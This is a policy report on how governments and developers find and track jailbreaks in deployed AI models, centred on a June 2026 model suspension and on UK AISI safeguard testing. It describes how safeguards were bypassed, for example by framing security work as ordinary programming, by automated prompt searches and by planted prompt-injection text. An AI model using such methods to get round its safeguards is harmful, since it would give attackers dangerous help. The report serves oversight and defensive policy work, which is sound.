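# Monitoring jailbreaks in deployed AI models: what government can do and what developers should have to do

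## What a jailbreak is and who looks for them

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Most of the models concerned are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The uses that developers try to block include writing malware and building chemical weapons. Developers look for jailbreaks in their own models, and government agencies, independent researchers and criminals look for them too. Policymakers need to work out whether public agencies can find and follow jailbreaks across the many models in use, and whether the law should make developers test continuously and report the flaws they find. Both answers depend on what kind of flaw a jailbreak is, and jailbreaks are only partly like bugs in ordinary software.

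### What safeguards consist of

Claude Fable 5, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, has four layers of safeguards: access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring.

Access controls determine who may use a model. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. In safety training, the developer adjusts the model's own parameters so that it declines dangerous requests. Classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that screen requests and outputs during the conversation and block the response when they detect a harmful task. When this happens on Fable 5, the user is notified and a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over the request, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In offline monitoring, the developer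 searches past use for patterns of misuse and can act against the accounts behind them. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly for this reason, which has lost it some goodwill, judging by its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

Because the layers are separate, people can disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this was no real jailbreak. It seems more useful to count only attacks that defeat the safeguards as a whole, so talking a model out of its trained refusal would not qualify if a classifier still stopped the dangerous answer. Under that definition, though, an outsider who has beaten one layer may honestly believe he has beaten them all.

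Defenders and attackers do some of the same work, so the classifiers also have to block some of it and allow the rest. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Ransomware falls in the prohibited category. Developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) is "high-risk dual use", and Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block that too, although professional security testers do it every day. Finding flaws that other tools can already find is "low-risk dual use", and debugging is benign. Anthropic deliberately has the classifiers block a large fraction of the low-risk requests and some benign ones as well. It calls these blocked but probably harmless requests the safety margin. A wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through but turns away more legitimate users.

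### How a jailbreak differs from a software vulnerability

A software vulnerability is usually a mistake in code, which programmers can fix by rewriting the faulty lines and issuing a patch. A language model has no such lines to rewrite. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that data shapes a machine-learning model, whereas a programmer's logic shapes ordinary software, so flaws in the model are often harder to identify precisely, yet can be easy to exploit. Anthropic also acknowledges that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

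Developers therefore repair a jailbreak by adjusting one of the layers, and they measure the result as a percentage of attempts blocked. After researchers at Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by Anthropic's own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't cover other jailbreak paths (a jailbreak path is one particular route past a model's safeguards). The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic later adjusted Fable 5's biology classifier in the other direction, so that it would trigger on many fewer benign requests than at launch.

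There is disagreement over how hard jailbreaks are to fix. Google holds that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, and it leaves jailbreaks out of its vulnerability disclosure programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reject this, arguing that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. (Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release.) The Fable 5 episode partly supports each side. Anthropic had its new classifier ready within three weeks, but accepted false alarms to get it out that quickly.

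The same method may also work on models from several firms. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". Ordinary software products can also share a faulty component, but their vendors can all install the corrected version. AI developers have no shared component to replace, so each has to adjust its own training and classifiers. A firm that never hears of the method will not know that it needs to do this.

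Developers may be unable to fix jailbreaks in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explains that users can easily remove trained refusals and turn off any accompanying classifiers, and that the developer cannot patch copies it no longer hosts.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

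A narrow jailbreak works only for particular requests or circumstances. In the Amazon finding, for example, the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. That report led to the model's suspension in June 2026, although Anthropic maintains that the technique elicited nothing beyond routine defensive work.

A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, but one that works on one company's model may fail on another's. UK AISI had found one in every system it had tested by the time of its report, which covers models released up to October 2025. Its testers used them to reliably extract forbidden information, about as accurately as from a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing in August 2026, mention a universal jailbreak that drew help with cyberattacks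 from a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On 30 June Anthropic said that nobody had yet found one for Fable 5, though it had already said that universal jailbreaks would likely be found eventually.

The danger of a jailbreak depends on both its breadth and what the attacker gains over the tools already available. Breadth matters because an attack often takes several steps, and a broad method is more likely to cover all of them. Anthropic illustrates the second factor with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else could have done so would have been severe, but the same jailbreak today would give an attacker nothing, because every scanner detects the flaw. Under Anthropic's draft severity scale, even a narrow and unreliable technique can receive a high rating if it yields one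 new critical vulnerability in software that everyone uses.

Counting jailbreaks doesn't help much either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models (models among the most capable of their time), all made by combining simple, public techniques. Blocking one jailbreak in such a model does not necessarily make it much safer.

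### Two kinds of test

A capability test measures what a model can do. In April 2026 CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, ran the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 285 security challenges. According to *Policy Pulse*, CAISI found it to be the most capable Chinese model to date, about eight months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. Safeguards interfere with such a test because a model that refuses a task looks the same as one that can't do it. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed.

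A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get past a model's safeguards. It is a form of red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker. In one of UK AISI's tests, an expert tried to find a universal jailbreak that would make a model answer forbidden questions about biological misuse, and the institute recorded how long this took. The result was a measure of effort, not proof that the model was secure.

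A reassuring result on a capability test is little evidence about how a model would do on a safeguard test, and vice versa. A capability test run with the safeguards off can't measure how well they work. UK AISI also found only a weak relationship between how capable models are and how well they resist attacks. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a standard set of capability questions, with the average success rate of attacks taken from a public competition. The R² was 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the differences in robustness. The exact figure should not carry much weight, because it comes from one benchmark and one collection of attacks. But UK AISI's explanation is plausible, which is that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

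Safeguard tests often count how many forbidden requests a model complies with, but UK AISI warns that compliance does not show whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them. A less capable model with weak safeguards may be less dangerous than a highly capable one with good safeguards. Results in one field also do not carry over to others, since UK AISI often found it much easier to get past safeguards outside biology.

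Safeguard tests also go out of date because new jailbreaks appear after release. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* therefore recommends that developers reassess their safeguards regularly, even those that were strong enough at launch.

### Who looks

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page explains. The centre's official NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. "CAISI" here refers to the centre under either name.

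The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals intelligence agency. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, its director uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have enough cyber capability to count as "covered frontier models". The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contains no corresponding test of safeguards.

UK AISI, founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 frontier systems. It tests both capabilities and safeguards, and it appears to have published more about safeguards than either American agency.

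Developers have the fullest access to their own models, and they also hire or invite outsiders to attack those models. Independent researchers have only the access the public has. Criminals use the same public access but have no reason to report what they find, so any count of known jailbreaks is a minimum. Criminals have already bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

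### Four duties under one name

People who want developers to carry "compliance responsibility" for jailbreaks may have quite different things in mind. The phrase covers four duties.

- A duty to test obliges the developer to look for jailbreaks. A law has to settle how often, and whether testing continues after release.
- A duty to report obliges the developer to tell a named body about certain flaws within a set time.
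- A duty to repair obliges it to fix what it finds. This is the hardest to write down, because a repair that stops 99% of attempts and inconveniences thousands of programmers may or may not be good enough.
- Liability means that the developer answers for failures, through penalties or through compensation to the people harmed.

A law can impose any one of these four duties without the others. A company required only to test could find a universal jailbreak and keep the result to itself. If the law required only reporting, an agency might receive only what companies happen to notice. Executive Order 14409 imposes none of the four on developers, because the review it sets up is voluntary.

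The duties can also conflict. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits may deter developers from documenting risks, because the record could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. On that reasoning, a company that faces liability but has no duty to test or report has an incentive not to look for risks. They offer this as a possible explanation for firms' silence, without direct proof that any firm has ignored a report for this reason.

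### Three findings

Three invented cases show where such duties would take hold.

Finding A is a narrow jailbreak that an outsider discovers and that has caused no known harm. The Amazon report on Fable 5 was close to this. The outsider needs somewhere to send the finding, and the developer has to decide whether fixing the jailbreak is worth blocking some legitimate requests.

Finding B is a universal jailbreak that the developer's own testers discover and that nobody else is known to have used. It is broader than A and much less visible. Agencies and rival firms, whose models may have the same weakness, learn of the method only if the company discloses it, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

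In finding C, someone has used a jailbreak in a real attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Russian cybercriminals have already done this. The developer may discover the misuse through its own monitoring or hear of it from a victim, and nobody may know then whether the jailbreak is narrow or universal. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on their own machines, the developer has no logs to search.

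## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic's customers could not use Claude Fable 5 from the night of 12 June 2026 until 1 July. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of the model's safeguards, and the Commerce Department responded with export controls so broad that Anthropic switched the model off worldwide. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

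Only part of the story is on the record. Anthropic published a statement on the night of the shutdown and a longer account on 30 June. Bloomberg's reporters saw both letters that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent to the company. Lutnick and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, posted their views on X, and one outside expert who read Amazon's report in private has described it. Almost everything else, including who called whom and who refused what, comes from unnamed people in the administration or close to the companies, most of whom had an interest in how the events were portrayed.

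### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released its first Mythos model in April to a small group of companies, through Project Glasswing, so they could fix their software before hackers got similar tools. Mythos could find previously unknown flaws and chain them into complete attacks without human help. Fable 5, launched on 9 June, was the first model of that class for the general public. Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

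Whether the government agreed to the launch is disputed. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told officials the launch date several times and they did not object. Two days later the company claimed explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Officials quoted in the same article accuse Anthropic of failing to honour the executive order on AI and cybersecurity that Trump had signed a week before the launch.

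Fable 5 had refused some security work, but did it when Amazon's researchers presented it as ordinary programming. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. But a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett (2026), for their Politico report *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, that Amazon was answering a request from the administration for feedback.

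At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios. It is unclear what they reported. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that all six companies found the workaround, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

The two sides also give different accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had talked to Anthropic for hours early that day, trying to get it to pull the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and offered no detail beyond a "national security threat". Cai and Haslett report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then argued in three calls that a specific bypass carried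 less risk than a broad one, but did not persuade Bessent or the White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national use either model without the government's permission, under threat of civil and criminal penalties. American export rules treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so the ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic says the letter did not specify the security concern, so the company had to infer what it had to fix.

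### The talks and the terms of release

On Saturday Sacks wrote on X that the administration wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington by Sunday and had a meeting scheduled at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the talks had ended with the controls still in place. Herrera and Nolan write that officials were reportedly insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, although many security experts say no developer knows how to build them.

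The officials eventually settled for less. On 26 June they let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk, operate and defend critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with its new classifier.

Anthropic published four undertakings to the government at the same time.

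- It will give designated agencies early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models, so that the agencies can test both before a broad release. Anthropic's engineers will work alongside them.
- It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and hand over the safeguards it builds in response for independent testing. It will also share its threat reports before publication and take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse that the executive order sets up.
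- It will set up teams for joint research on the government's security priorities and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the industry.

It is hard to tell how much of the list resulted from the suspension, because Anthropic describes it as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. Lutnick's second letter adds little. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that he wrote that the company had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Anthropic's published undertakings set no deadline for notifying the government, do not define a significant jailbreak, and name no penalty for failing to report one. The promise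 to notify would presumably cover a universal jailbreak found by Anthropic's own testers (finding B), but Anthropic itself would judge whether it was significant.

### How much the bypass gave an attacker

The government feared that the bypass turned Fable 5 into Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) sets out the case Sacks made publicly. He wrote that a trusted partner had broken the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos, and that Amodei declined to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He argued that a bypass allowing people to operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. Fox Business also reports that the workaround opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. But Axios's sources, describing the same report by Amazon, spoke only of access to "portions" of Mythos,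 a considerably weaker claim.

Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. In more detailed tests that it published on 30 June, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic named in its comparison could produce the same exploit code as Fable 5, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much less capable model.

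Anthropic did not mention the exploit code in its statement of 12 June. Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block exploit development, so the safeguards failed, whatever one thinks of the consequences. Anthropic's description of the whole episode as routine defensive work therefore seems a little generous.

The most detailed outside assessment comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities. Anthropic sent her the Amazon report and asked for her opinion. She told Matteo Wong of *The Atlantic* that she was not paid for it (quoted in Willison, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with published vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. They then turned the models' output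 into test scripts through several manual steps. She concludes that this did not bypass the guardrails, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day.

Her description to the Washington Examiner was less favourable to Anthropic. In *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, she said the researchers "were trying to bypass the Fable guardrails" and that someone could turn the resulting scripts into proof-of-concept code. The two descriptions are compatible, because a model has to locate a flaw to fix it, and an attacker can use the location as well as a defender can.

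Moussouris also predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model less useful for defence. This was half right, since the new classifier blocks the technique but also raises more false alarms.

On the available evidence, Anthropic's account of what the researchers obtained from Fable 5 is more convincing than the government's. Anthropic named the models it compared, so anyone with the Amazon report could check the result. Moussouris, who had read the report, also thought it showed nothing alarming. No official has published evidence that the bypass gave access to anything unique to Mythos.

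Anthropic says that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capability, but the comparison it published covers only the flaws and the one exploit in Amazon's report, so it doesn't settle what abilities the technique could have unlocked. Known vulnerabilities and planted flaws make a convenient test because researchers can check the answers, but flaws that small models can also find cannot show whether a bypass reaches the abilities that only a Mythos-class model has. Testing that would have required trying the technique on hard, unsolved targets to see whether the safeguards still held. Anthropic may well have run such tests.

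Anthropic's other main argument was that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks, if applied consistently, would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to them. That vulnerability is hard to dispute, given how often testers succeed against every model they try. The administration's standard may have been narrower than Anthropic assumed, though. An official told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On that reading, a jailbreak would justify a recall only in a model at or above Mythos level, which would exclude other firms' existing products. Their future models would still be exposed to recall, since developers will keep passing that bar and testers will keep finding narrow jailbreaks. Within two weeks the administration had asked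 OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

### What the NSA and CAISI did

*Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that White House officials asked the NSA to help review the finding, and that the agency told them Fable 5's guardrails could be removed. Cai and Haslett heard a similar account from a White House official, who said that after running Amazon's results past the NSA "they felt they had 'proof'". Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and it is unclear from either account whether the NSA's analysts attacked the model themselves or only read what Amazon had written.

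UK AISI had found ways past the guardrails of every model it had tested by the time of its trends report. Officials deciding whether to recall a product therefore needed to know how much work a bypass took and how much dangerous capability it gave the user, not only whether one was possible. If the NSA gave them an estimate of either, it has not been made public.

If the *Washington Post* is right, the NSA was not a disinterested reviewer either. Herrera and Nolan cite its report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to the list of Mythos users that the government had approved, and the administration suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. The NSA knew Mythos's strengths at first hand, as it was already using the model in April, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's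 Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). It also seems to have had a say in Fable 5's return. On 27 June, Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that other agencies considered the model safe to return but that the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet approved it.

CAISI's role is better documented at the end of the episode than at the beginning. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's account of the government testers' view. CAISI could not publish its own because the administration had stopped it from publishing its model assessments that month, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

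Transformer, a publication on AI policy, calls CAISI "only peripherally involved" in the decision to impose the controls. It reports that the centre seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and that its head, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. CAISI therefore had relevant expertise and probably its own test results at the time of the decision, but neither seems to have influenced it much. The Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, formally issued the controls. But Transformer attributes the decision to a contest for influence among people the president listens to, including Sacks, Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Trump approved the decision, the *Washington Examiner* reports.

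Lutnick later said in a post on X, quoted in Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, that his department had worked closely with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5". But neither side has cited a statute that requires anyone to approve an AI model before release, and the executive order's review is voluntary.

CAISI praised the old safeguards, while the NSA concluded that they could be stripped away. Both agencies may be right, since even the strongest safeguards on the market can have a gap that a patient tester finds. They seem to have answered different questions, and nobody has described a procedure for combining their answers before Lutnick sent the letter.

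### The case for the government's caution

The best defence of the government starts with the capabilities that the safeguards were meant to contain. General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA, told Senator Mark Warner that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours" during an authorised exercise. This is Warner's account, reported by *The Economist* and repeated by TechSpot, so it is several steps removed from Rudd, and the conditions of the exercise are unknown. TechSpot dates the briefing to 11 June, the same day as Jassy's call. Even a much milder result would have frightened anyone responsible for government networks who then heard that the public edition of the model had a flaw in its safeguards.

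On 12 June officials could not tell whether the bypass was narrow and harmless or the first piece of something broader. Anthropic, which stood to lose most from a recall, had reassured them, but one of its largest investors, which had no obvious reason to harm it, had warned them. Anthropic had also said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for unrestricted public release, and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. The government could give customers their model back, as it later did, but it could not reverse an attack on a bank or a power grid. Officials say they first asked for a voluntary withdrawal, and a source familiar with their thinking told Axios that a pause by Anthropic would have been enough to avoid the controls. Anthropic's side denies that it ever refused to fix the problem.

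This is a reasonable argument for a short pause to test the bypass properly, but it gives much less support to what the government did. Ninety minutes is too short to train a classifier, so withdrawing the model was the only realistic option. The ban was based on nationality, which has little to do with the danger of a jailbreak, and it cut off allied researchers along with adversaries. "This was not well thought-out," said Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California, an expert on export controls, in Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told *Fortune* that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

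The removal of Mythos 5 is even harder to explain by the jailbreak. Its users were vetted partners who already had the model with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them little they didn't already have. Removing Mythos 5 took a defensive tool away from companies that were using it to repair critical software. Nearly 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the restrictions, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

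Suspicion of foreign access would better explain why Mythos 5 was included. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, from a single unnamed source, that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. The company was also suing the Pentagon in a separate dispute over military uses of its models, though Sacks denied any connection. If either the suspected access or the Pentagon dispute drove the decision, the suspension is weaker evidence about how governments respond to jailbreaks than it looks.

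### Finding the flaw and judging it

An outside company found this flaw within about two days of the launch, after the government's testers, UK AISI and Anthropic's staff had all worked on the same safeguards. This reflects less badly on the earlier testers than it might seem, because Anthropic has emphasised their search for universal jailbreaks, which none of them found, and had said at launch that it expected narrow ones. If CAISI did test the model just before the shutdown, it may have missed this jailbreak path, or found it and thought it unimportant, but there is no public information that shows which.

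Amazon was also an unusual outsider. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, supplied much of Anthropic's computing and belonged to Project Glasswing. Its chief executive could speak to the treasury secretary on the day he raised the matter. An independent researcher with the same result would probably have written to Anthropic and waited. Whether the administration asked Amazon for feedback or heard of the finding by chance, it depended on a company to report it, and a criminal who had found the same method would not have done so.

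When the report arrived, officials had no agreed way to judge how serious the bypass was. Anthropic later conceded that governments lack a common standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and it is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. In June each side used the measure that suited it. Sacks judged the bypass by the power of the model behind the safeguards, while Anthropic judged it by what the researchers had actually extracted. Anthropic's draft scale follows the company's approach in June, because it also starts from what attackers gain over existing tools.

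Even with an agreed scale, somebody other than Anthropic would have had to do the scoring. Comparing Fable 5 with other public models need not have taken long, because Anthropic was already reporting on the evening of 12 June that those models could find the same flaws. With a copy of Amazon's report, CAISI could presumably have made that comparison before Lutnick sent his letter.

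## How much work it takes to test one model's safeguards

Checking a reported bypass takes much less work than searching a model for unreported ones. Most of the public evidence about such searches comes from UK AISI. In the cases with published figures, its experts needed at most a few hours to find one universal jailbreak. No agency, whatever its budget, can find every jailbreak or show that none is left.

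### How UK AISI attacks a model

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) opens with four experts in London trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. At first they asked in different ways. When it kept refusing, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and eventually they got a full set of instructions. The team passes such results to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

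The team, led by Xander Davies, looks in particular for universal jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this work, Davies is concerned with harmful processes that take many exchanges with the model, so his team has little interest in a method that works only once.

Developers give these testers far more access than customers get. For work on biological misuse, OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with certain guardrails removed, and its internal policy guidance. It also let the testers read its monitoring models' reasoning and switched off some safeguards so they could attack individual components. UK AISI's team combined specialists in attacking AI systems with specialists in biosecurity.

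OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family of models in July 2026. While testing the models, UK AISI could also see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). (A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests and safeguards.) A criminal sees only whether the model answers, and may lose their account after a few suspicious requests. UK AISI's times therefore show how long well-informed experts need with the developer's help, not how long a criminal would need.

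This help is voluntary, because UK AISI has no regulatory power. The New York Times reports that its researchers receive no information about how developers train the leading models, although UK AISI claims privileged access to their "development approaches". UK AISI keeps much of its research private, so the published results are only part of what it knows.

### How long a universal jailbreak took

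UK AISI's December 2025 trends report compares the safeguards of two unnamed models, released six months apart, against requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier model's safeguards in 10 minutes using a public weakness. The later model required a new universal jailbreak, which took an expert over seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. It attributes the progress to additional layers of safeguards and to developers' greater efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly.

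Other models improved much less. UK AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some very recent releases, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. Even within one field of misuse, safeguards covered some requests better than others, and models answered some forbidden requests without any jailbreak.

In 2026, UK AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had provided, including those where the model works as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

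UK AISI and OpenAI worked on GPT-5.6's safeguards in rounds. UK AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the system, and UK AISI attacked it again. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round up to the launch, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and the jailbroken model seemed to keep its skill on public tests of offensive hacking. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

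The figures suggest that better safeguards increased the time needed to get past them from minutes to about a working day for testers with inside help, and that OpenAI's had not increased it much further by July 2026. The difference between seven hours in 2025 and six in 2026 is not evidence of a trend, because the tests covered different fields and models, and one expert's luck could account for it.

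It is harder to say whether any model has withstood testing. In May The New York Times reported that UK AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. The best candidate since then is Fable 5, which still had no known universal jailbreak on 30 June, a better result than either OpenAI model achieved. But this is the developer's own account, and the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about three days by then. Transformer reports that Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable lists multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found.

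OpenAI also claims that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model (*Safety overview*, 2026). According to *Path to Astra*, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, while Sol refuses 59%. These percentages measure the models' trained refusals, so the classifiers may well stop many of the requests that the models don't refuse. The percentages also don't show how many hours an expert would need to invent a new attack.

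### Why the search cannot be complete

There are too many possible inputs to test them all. If a model accepted only 20-word messages drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there would be about 10<sup>94</sup> possible messages, far more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all of them would be nonsense, but real models also accept much longer messages, images and files, and nobody has a way to work out in advance which inputs are safe.

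Long conversations give attackers more ways past the safeguards. OpenAI estimates that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns. This partly favours the defender, because an attacker who needs a separate jailbreak for every turn soon faces a lot of work. The length also slows testing. A request that looks harmless can be one step in an attack, so OpenAI runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations, and a red team has to act out whole attacks to test them.

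Tools also give attackers more routes. A model that searches the web or opens documents reads text its user did not write, and an attacker can plant instructions in that text, a technique called prompt injection. Against known attacks of this kind, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 on connectors, which link the model to outside services, but 0.910 on search and function calls, where OpenAI used stronger attacks.

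Any test also covers only some of the versions in use. GPT-5.6 consists of three models: Sol, Terra and Luna. Sol and Terra have classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it generates an answer, which OpenAI tunes separately for each model, but Luna does not have these classifiers. Vetted users can get more permissive settings. According to an update to OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company released a new version of Sol in ChatGPT in August but kept the July version in Codex, its coding product. OpenAI says the non-profit SecureBio examined two configurations of Astra with safeguards, as well as versions for capability tests.

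Some changes will also loosen the safeguards. OpenAI blocks about ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity on Sol than on earlier models, and it has promised to reduce the inconvenience to harmless users over time. Developers can rerun old jailbreaks after each change, as OpenAI did with Astra, to check whether the old weaknesses are still fixed, but these tests can't reveal new ones.

### What automated attacks add

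Programs can try far more prompts than people can. OpenAI ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 that would have taken a single A100, a common AI chip, over 700,000 hours, or about 80 years. The company used several search methods, including reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its attacks by trial and error.

OpenAI then tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks on which the model may make hundreds of tool calls. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The jailbreak therefore barely reduced the model's skill, which matters because some jailbreaks impair a model too much for it to be very useful. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, it succeeded on none.

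Automated attacks also work against strong defences. In February 2026 UK AISI announced a technique, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation is attractive to a public agency because staff can rerun the attack after each update, using computing power rather than expert time.

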